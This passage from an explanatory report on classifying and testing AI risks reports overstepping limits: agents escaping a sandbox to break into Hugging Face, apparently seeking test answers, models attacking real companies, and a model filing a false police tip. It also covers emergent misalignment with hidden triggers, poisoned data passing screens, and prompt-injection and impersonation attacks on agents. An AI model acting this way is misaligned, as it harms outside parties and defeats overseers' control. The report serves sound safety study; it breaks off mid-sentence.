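However, a few well-documented cases do not show which harms are more common, and a regulator with only twenty inspectors has to choose between them. Fry's example of food safety shows how hard this is even in an old field. Inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worked under the same European rules but scored risks by very different methods and reached different results.

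Fry criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk without showing how anyone worked out the probabilities. The Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, such as policing or school admissions. One defence of this approach is that it lets regulators act before anyone has good figures, but it also means that the word "risk" suggests more calculation than the Act contains.

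Wisakanto and colleagues partly address the lack of figures by asking assessors for broad bands, such as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, along with the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A band can still be a guess, and people may forget that once it is in a table. But it lets others see roughly how worried the assessor is and argue about it. This seems better than giving no estimate when somebody has described the harm. Fry is right that no probability is available for a harm nobody has described, so a band would not help there.

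### The escape that reached Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents involving AI agents have known dates, so they can be used to check the classifications. For each incident, it matters whether anyone had described that kind of event, whether anyone had predicted that particular case, and how long people took to notice it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out and spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently looking for the test answers.

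People had already described this kind of event. OpenAI built a sandbox, so someone there must have thought an agent might do something harmful outside one. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face described the attack as matching a scenario the industry had been anticipating.

Researchers had already measured part of the hazard. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) points to ExploitGym, a benchmark published two months earlier with 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The best model succeeded at 157. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that AI systems had been cheating on benchmarks for years. It calls the escape "a natural outgrowth" of cheating and hacking ability, but rejects attempts to play it down.

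Nobody seems to have predicted this particular case. The flaw was new, and OpenAI's report says the agents communicated with each other "unexpectedly" through internal software. But agents had already used the same software to communicate in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. As with the warnings before Deepwater Horizon, the importance of these events is easier to see afterwards, but they happened in the same system through which the agents later escaped.

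The escape also resembles Aven's example of an event that an analyst has considered and ruled out. People who trust a sandbox have considered escape and concluded that the sandbox will prevent it. If they are confident enough, they may stop watching the agents. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi says the agents ran for days without human monitoring and calls this "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure".

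Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later came to see the cause as models resorting to unwanted strategies when tasks were hard. A better sandbox deals with the security flaw, but the company also has to address the models' behaviour, because a model that cheats when a task is hard may do so wherever it works.

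### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic describes four incidents, all during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point.

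Anthropic concluded that the incidents did not involve a new kind of failure. It had already reported milder forms of both problems it found: models that interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and models that keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. But its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The incidents also changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The hazard was a known unknown in the strict sense, since Anthropic had described it but had not established what would trigger it or how bad it could get.

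The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, but AISI has since ended the practice.

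### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a set of less serious cases, such as models working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for police tips. The model filled it in, posing as someone who might have seen a suspect.

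Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out using forms. Whoever wrote them had clearly thought about harm to other people's websites, but it is less clear whether a model should have recognised a false tip as "destructive". Like the order to "clear my inbox", the instruction depended on a word whose meaning its author had not needed to spell out before.

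Most of the cases in the October report involve what Anthropic calls persistence, where a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits this description poorly because nothing was blocking the model. The repository lists false information from AI as a category, and anyone could have predicted that an agent on the open web might do something unwelcome. Both of these are too general to suggest checking for police forms. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the incident, even if nobody had foreseen a false tip.

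Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police in the second week of October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay unacceptable.

OpenAI has disclosed other cases too. In September, according to Fortune, it published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models.

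### The incidents compared

| Incident | Had anybody described this kind of event? | Had anybody predicted this case? | How long until people noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape that reached Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Yes, and OpenAI had built a sandbox | Apparently not, despite signs of trouble from May | Days |
| Four break-ins (Anthropic) | Yes, and Anthropic had reported milder forms | No, according to Anthropic | About seven months for the earliest |
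| False police tip (Anthropic) | Only in broad terms | Apparently not | 72 days |

For both the escape and the break-ins, the answers in the middle columns are opposite. This helps explain why some commentators can call an event long expected while others call it completely unforeseen. Both are right at their own level of detail. A description is useful for preventing accidents if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent may escape from its test environment" is specific enough, because it suggests better isolation and constant monitoring. "AI may produce false information" suggests little to someone writing instructions for a web-browsing agent.

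None of the incidents is a clear unknown unknown, but this is weak evidence that unknown unknowns are rare, because companies find incidents by searching for them and have to decide what to search for. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. This scan missed other transcripts in which a model had been online, including one with a January break-in that Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity. The search could still have missed a failure that left no trace of internet use.

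The grid has no obvious place for harm that has already happened without anybody noticing. For 72 days, the false tip was in both Anthropic's logs and the police's records without either organisation knowing. The nearest label is unknown known, although here the knowledge was in an unread file rather than in somebody else's head. Agents make this situation more common because they can produce records much faster than people can read them. The usual remedies for unknown knowns, wider reading and consulting experts, would not have turned up the tip, but a program that checked the logs each night might have.

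Once people have noticed an incident, they can try to measure the risk. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that recreated parts of the break-ins. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of them, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models behaved in similar ways in about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and it still lacks a figure for how often these models would attack a real company.

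## Behaviour that nobody specified, from training and from interaction

Developers specify a language model's behaviour only loosely. They choose its data, training method and instructions, and find out what it does by running it. For example, nobody told Anthropic's model to send false tips to the police or asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

Emergent behaviour, which nobody specified, can appear when developers make a model larger, when training on a narrow task changes how a model behaves elsewhere, and when agents interact with one another and with people. This limits how far testers can rely on tests of something simpler than the finished system. Tests of a small model may not predict how a larger one behaves, tests of only the retrained task may miss changes elsewhere, and tests of single agents may miss bad behaviour that appears when they interact.

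### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

Under the scaling laws, a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers can fit this curve to small models and work out in advance how well a much larger one will predict text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this regularity with particular abilities, which can improve abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with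 fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters managed 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion managed 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

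The two patterns are compatible because arithmetic is a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict, so the model can go from failing at addition to succeeding with hardly any effect on its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average for a season.

They argue that this combination encourages companies to release models they do not fully understand. Predictable loss makes a large investment look safe, because the next model will almost certainly be better on average. But the loss curve doesn't show what else the model will be able to do, or whether any of it is harmful. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay hidden until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any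 topic.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of these jumps. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance using the same general design, so GPT-3's developers had misdiagnosed its failure.

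Some training methods also seemed to work only on large models. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models on tasks phrased as instructions. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those with around 100 billion. A developer who had tried the method on a small model would have had reason to abandon it. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design, so the threshold was not fixed.

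### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a task has *L* steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that success at one step does not affect the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, then:

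chance of success = *p*ᴸ

On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.80 succeeds 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent of the time. Raising the accuracy per step to 0.95 increases the success rate to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of right steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
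| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The number of right steps rises steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.6 per cent chance of answering each question perfectly has about a 55 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. A tester who sees a zero will probably conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

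Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Many of the claimed abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and over 92 per cent of those claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

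The formula assumes that a model's errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, and when errors cluster the formula can be badly wrong. A model that solves eight problems in ten perfectly and gets every step of the other two wrong also has an accuracy of 0.80 per step, but it succeeds 80 per cent of the time rather than the 11 per cent the formula gives.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They warned that strict scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that many jumps occur on tasks where the model picks a category, so a lack of partial credit for intermediate steps can't fully explain them. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

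Later researchers have found jumps that remain when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two multiple-choice exams, and compared their results with their loss instead of their size. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, and so did two continuous measures that give credit for putting more probability on the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks that show a sharp jump even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too, with several continuous measures changing together. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*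 (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

The evidence so far suggests that scoring explains many of the famous jumps but not all of them. Even the jumps it explains can matter when assessing a risk, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind. If an agent must complete ten steps to break into a company's network, raising its accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 makes its attacks succeed more than five times as often, even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

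Smooth improvement can still give a warning if somebody measures it. A tester who has thought of the break-in and worked out its steps can track the accuracy of each step while the overall success rate is still near zero. That makes the danger a known unknown instead of a surprise. But nobody can track partial progress towards an ability they have not thought of. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that its models' progress in robotics had come from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve those skills. Anthropic had tested for this ability and found it. A company with no interest in robots would have had no test to reveal the same ability in its model.

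### When loss left its own trend

In Ganguli and colleagues' contrast, loss was the predictable part, but it has recently departed from its earlier trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

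Scaling laws do not predict how quickly a company will add computing power, data and parameters or find better ways to use them, so this does not show that the laws failed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research all at once. gw presents this as the ordinary explanation that other explanations need to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

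The measurements may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

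If gw is right, people inside OpenAI had good reason to expect faster progress, but outsiders who extrapolated the earlier trend did not. The acceleration would then have been an unknown known for the outsiders, and their forecast would have been badly wrong even if every scaling law had held exactly.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach a model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According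 to Mowshowitz, pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Tracking loss alone would therefore have revealed very little about the new abilities models gained in those years.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

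Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave people dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, another model classed about 20 per cent of the answers as misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

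The rate was about 6 per cent on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20 per cent figure does not apply to questions in general. Most answers were therefore still acceptable, and a tester who asked only a few questions could easily have missed the problem.

Betley and colleagues used comparison models to find out what caused the effect. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the users in the examples had requested it for a computer security lesson. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the assistant's apparent deception of its user also mattered. The misaligned model may have learned to act like a malicious assistant in general because such an assistant would produce the examples, but the researchers did not claim to have a full explanation.

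They also checked whether they had merely weakened the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A model they deliberately trained to accept such requests accepted more of them but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A standard refusal test would therefore have been a poor way to detect the new problem.

In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when a question included the phrase and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen a well-behaved model.

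The researchers found the effect by accident while studying something else. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. This makes it one of the better candidates for an unknown unknown in AI, although the survey can show only that its participants did not expect it. Researchers rarely collect such evidence from people who do not yet know the result.

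Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so researchers could study it with little compute. Their models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier open model, so the misaligned answers were not simply the result of fine-tuning damaging the models' ability to write.

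Two studies from late 2026 suggest that inspecting the training data is not a dependable defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write data for a small model and practise against a safety screen. Claude eventually found data that passed the screen and still caused misalignment, mostly through fiction and role-play. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data to harmful data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden trigger in small models.

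### Six agents and twenty researchers

Testing a model on its own doesn't show how it will behave when it has tools, a memory and several people giving it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them over two weeks and try to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory stored in text files and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too.

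Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases. One is a success, in which an agent taught another to download research papers and the two worked out why the first attempts had failed. The table shows the other ten, with the nearest familiar problem in the last column. The researchers ran the final case after the two weeks ended.

| What the researchers did | What the agent did | Familiar problem |
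|---|---|---|
| Told an agent a secret, then asked it to delete the email about it | Wiped its own email set-up | None that fits closely |
| Made requests without being the owner | Carried out most of them, including listing 124 emails | Missing access control |
| Asked for whole emails instead of the private facts in them | Disclosed a bank account number and a Social Security number | Leak through an indirect request |
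| Told two agents to keep answering each other | Exchanged messages for about an hour | Endless loop |
| Sent ten large attachments | Took in data until the email server stopped working | Overload attack |
| Asked about politically sensitive subjects | Broke off with an "unknown error" | Censorship by the model's provider |
| Complained about a breach of privacy and rejected every remedy | Deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server | Emotional manipulation |
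| Adopted the owner's display name in a new private chat | Wiped its files and gave away administrative access | Impersonation |
| Put instructions in a document that the agent consulted | Tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server | Indirect prompt injection |
| Posed as the owner and announced a false emergency | Sent a defamatory message to its contacts | Impersonation |

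Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. In the case in the table, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these instructions about half the time at first. When it refused, the researcher reworded them until it complied.

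The agents withstood attacks in five further cases. One rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake system commands, and another refused to forge the sender of an email even after the researcher described the request as a harmless exercise. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attack doesn't prove an agent safe. Several people tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new private chat, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempts.

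The set-up was also unusually permissive. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, comes with security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and the researchers did not follow it. The results show what can go wrong with agents like these, but not how often it would happen to an owner who followed the advice.

### Whether the attacks found unknown unknowns

Shapira and colleagues describe this kind of testing as well suited to finding "unknown unknowns", because a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. It is, but it doesn't prove that nobody had anticipated the weakness. The participants deliberately used familiar methods, including impersonation, social pressure, overloading and prompt injection, and the paper cites earlier work on agents caught in loops. By the definitions in the awareness-understanding matrix, most of the ten failures were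 known unknowns, because these kinds of failure were already known but nobody had established what would trigger them in this system.

Behaviours that nobody was trying to cause are better candidates for unknown unknowns. During an attempt to start a loop, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second Flux, and publicly posted its source code to compare itself with the other agent. In the constitution case, Ash sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave the attacker a possible route to a second target. In the case of the secret, the researcher wanted to know whether Ash would tell its owner. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email set-up. The researcher approved, but the email was still on the provider's website afterwards.

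The study does not include a search of earlier work, so it does not establish that nobody had described such behaviour before, but the participants had at least not planned for it. The familiar attacks were useful mainly because they put the agents in unusual situations, where the researchers could notice things they were not looking for. A fixed benchmark that recorded only whether Ash kept the secret would not have recorded the wiped email program.

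Some failures happened without an attacker. An agent told to "check your email and respond when appropriate" answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. In another case, a user stepped in every few messages to keep two agents talking. An owner thought the conversation was endless, panicked and shut one of the agents down.

### Group behaviour that older theories predict

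Some unspecified behaviour is not hard to foresee. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, ran simulations, each with 1,000 agents discussing American politics. Each agent began with an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right, chose whom to talk to, wrote messages to persuade others and updated its opinion after reading theirs. The agents formed camps, although no rule required it. The share holding neutral opinions fell from 40 per cent to 22.5 per cent on party allegiance, 5.1 per cent on banning abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. The agents also increasingly talked to others who agreed with them.

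The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because agents with right-leaning opinions more often produced statements that contradicted those opinions. When Piao and colleagues then had the agents check their own messages for consistency, the two camps became balanced but polarisation remained. This suggests that the polarisation came from the conversations and not just from a bias in the model. The instruction to persuade others probably contributed, and the models had also learned from much human political argument.

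Piao and colleagues note that this result agrees with existing theories in which people become more extreme by exchanging arguments with others like themselves. A developer who tested each agent separately would have missed the effect, but could have listed it in advance after reading those theories. For a developer who had not read them, the effect was an unknown known, and reading them would have been more useful than running many more tests.

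### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties, complexity and tight coupling, to explain why some systems keep producing unexpected accidents. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack in which to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up between two departments can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how its parts affect one another. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

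Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, even if the staff are competent. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and somebody had left the valves on the backup supply closed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but the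 operators could not see how they fitted together in time to act.

Perrow argued that safety devices do not always help, because every new device is another part that can fail or mislead people. He also saw a conflict in running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict procedures that everyone follows immediately, and an organisation can't easily have both.

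Groups of agents can have both properties. By sharing the constitution, Ash created a connection that nobody had designed between an outsider's document and a second agent's behaviour. When it accepted an impostor as its owner, it wiped its files without waiting for a second person to approve. Perrow's theory fits these cases only partly, because he was writing about accidents and both cases involved an attacker. It fits better when harmless programs cause harm in combination, as when the backup service in the invented example copied the deletion of a mailbox. An owner may be unable to list every way in which several agents could affect one another but, following the theory, can loosen the coupling by delaying deletions or requiring approval for them.

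In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling clearly enough to be measured. If investigators judge a system to be complex only after it has had a strange accident, the theory can't be disproved. Other researchers have studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that such "high reliability organizations", which they associate with nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, will one day operate AI systems. These organisations show that careful practice can make serious accidents rare, even if it can't rule them out. But their staff have had decades to learn how their equipment fails, whereas the owner of an AI agent may replace the model inside it several times a year.

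### When agents check one another

Teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent, even though having agents check one another is a natural safeguard. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigates why, using tasks from software development and consulting. It attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked for problems less, and when they found one, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

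One possible remedy is to make a single agent responsible for safety and tell it exactly what to check. The owner would have to test this on the whole team, because testing each agent alone cannot show how the agents will divide the work.

*Agents of Chaos* describes two cases that show how agents can influence each other's judgement. In the first, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the message, and each treated the other's agreement as support. But both had checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. In the second case, Mira moved a file at a researcher's request. Doug, which had refused the same request, warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied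 that it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this rule in Mira's memory files, so they could not tell whether Mira would follow it the next time somebody asked.

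## What a finite number of tests can show about rare failures

Passing every test is weak evidence that a system has no rare failures. In the invented mailbox example, the agent deleted everything in six of 200 runs, or 3 per cent. If 3 per cent is the true rate, a researcher who stopped after 20 runs would have had a 54 per cent chance of seeing no deletions. A simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a given number of tests without a failure. For a system that millions of people use, that rate is often uncomfortably high.

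### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p*, and that the result of one test does not affect the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so:

chance of passing *n* tests in a row = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who has seen *n* clean tests can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would be too lucky to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

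*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

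If a system's true failure rate were above the bound, it would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound doesn't predict how often the system will fail. A system that has passed all 10,000 tests may never fail, or it may fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses, and the tests can't show which.

The rule also applies only when no test fails. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. A tester who wants to show a failure rate below one in a million then needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure, instead of three million.

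### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 how long it would take to test software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

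Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took the falling failure rate of a real program, assumed the trend would continue and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because testing is unlikely to reveal a bug that rarely causes a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit as a bet on the future. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program, and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing:

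chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for a given number of hours without failing has an even chance of running for the same number of hours again without failing. Likewise, a program that has passed 10,000 tests without failing has an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without a failure. It has a 95 per cent chance of getting through only about the next 526.

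Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting a requirement of one failure in a billion hours would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not as excessive as it may sound.

A tester who already has good reason to trust a system needs less new evidence. The developer's record can provide some of that trust, but rarely enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if *n* earlier products all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company with five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which is far too low for an aircraft, though it may be good enough for a spelling checker.

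*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If there were some deaths, measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

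Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car doesn't injure people too often. Test drives can therefore settle the question for injuries, but not for deaths.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli noted that testing takes much less time when people use a system rarely but can test it quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years.

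Three million chatbot tests of one minute each, run 1,000 at a time, would take 50 hours. Three million agent tasks of eight hours each, also run 1,000 at a time, would take about 2.7 years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. Judging whether each result was acceptable, at a minute per result, would take one person more than 25 years of full-time work, so testers usually use another model to judge the results, and that model also makes mistakes.

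### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three takes into account only whether the system passed each test, but a language model can pass narrowly. Developers normally have it choose its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these narrow passes to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

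They start by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the model the same thing many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer from the probabilities the model gives to each token. They then convert *p* into a score:

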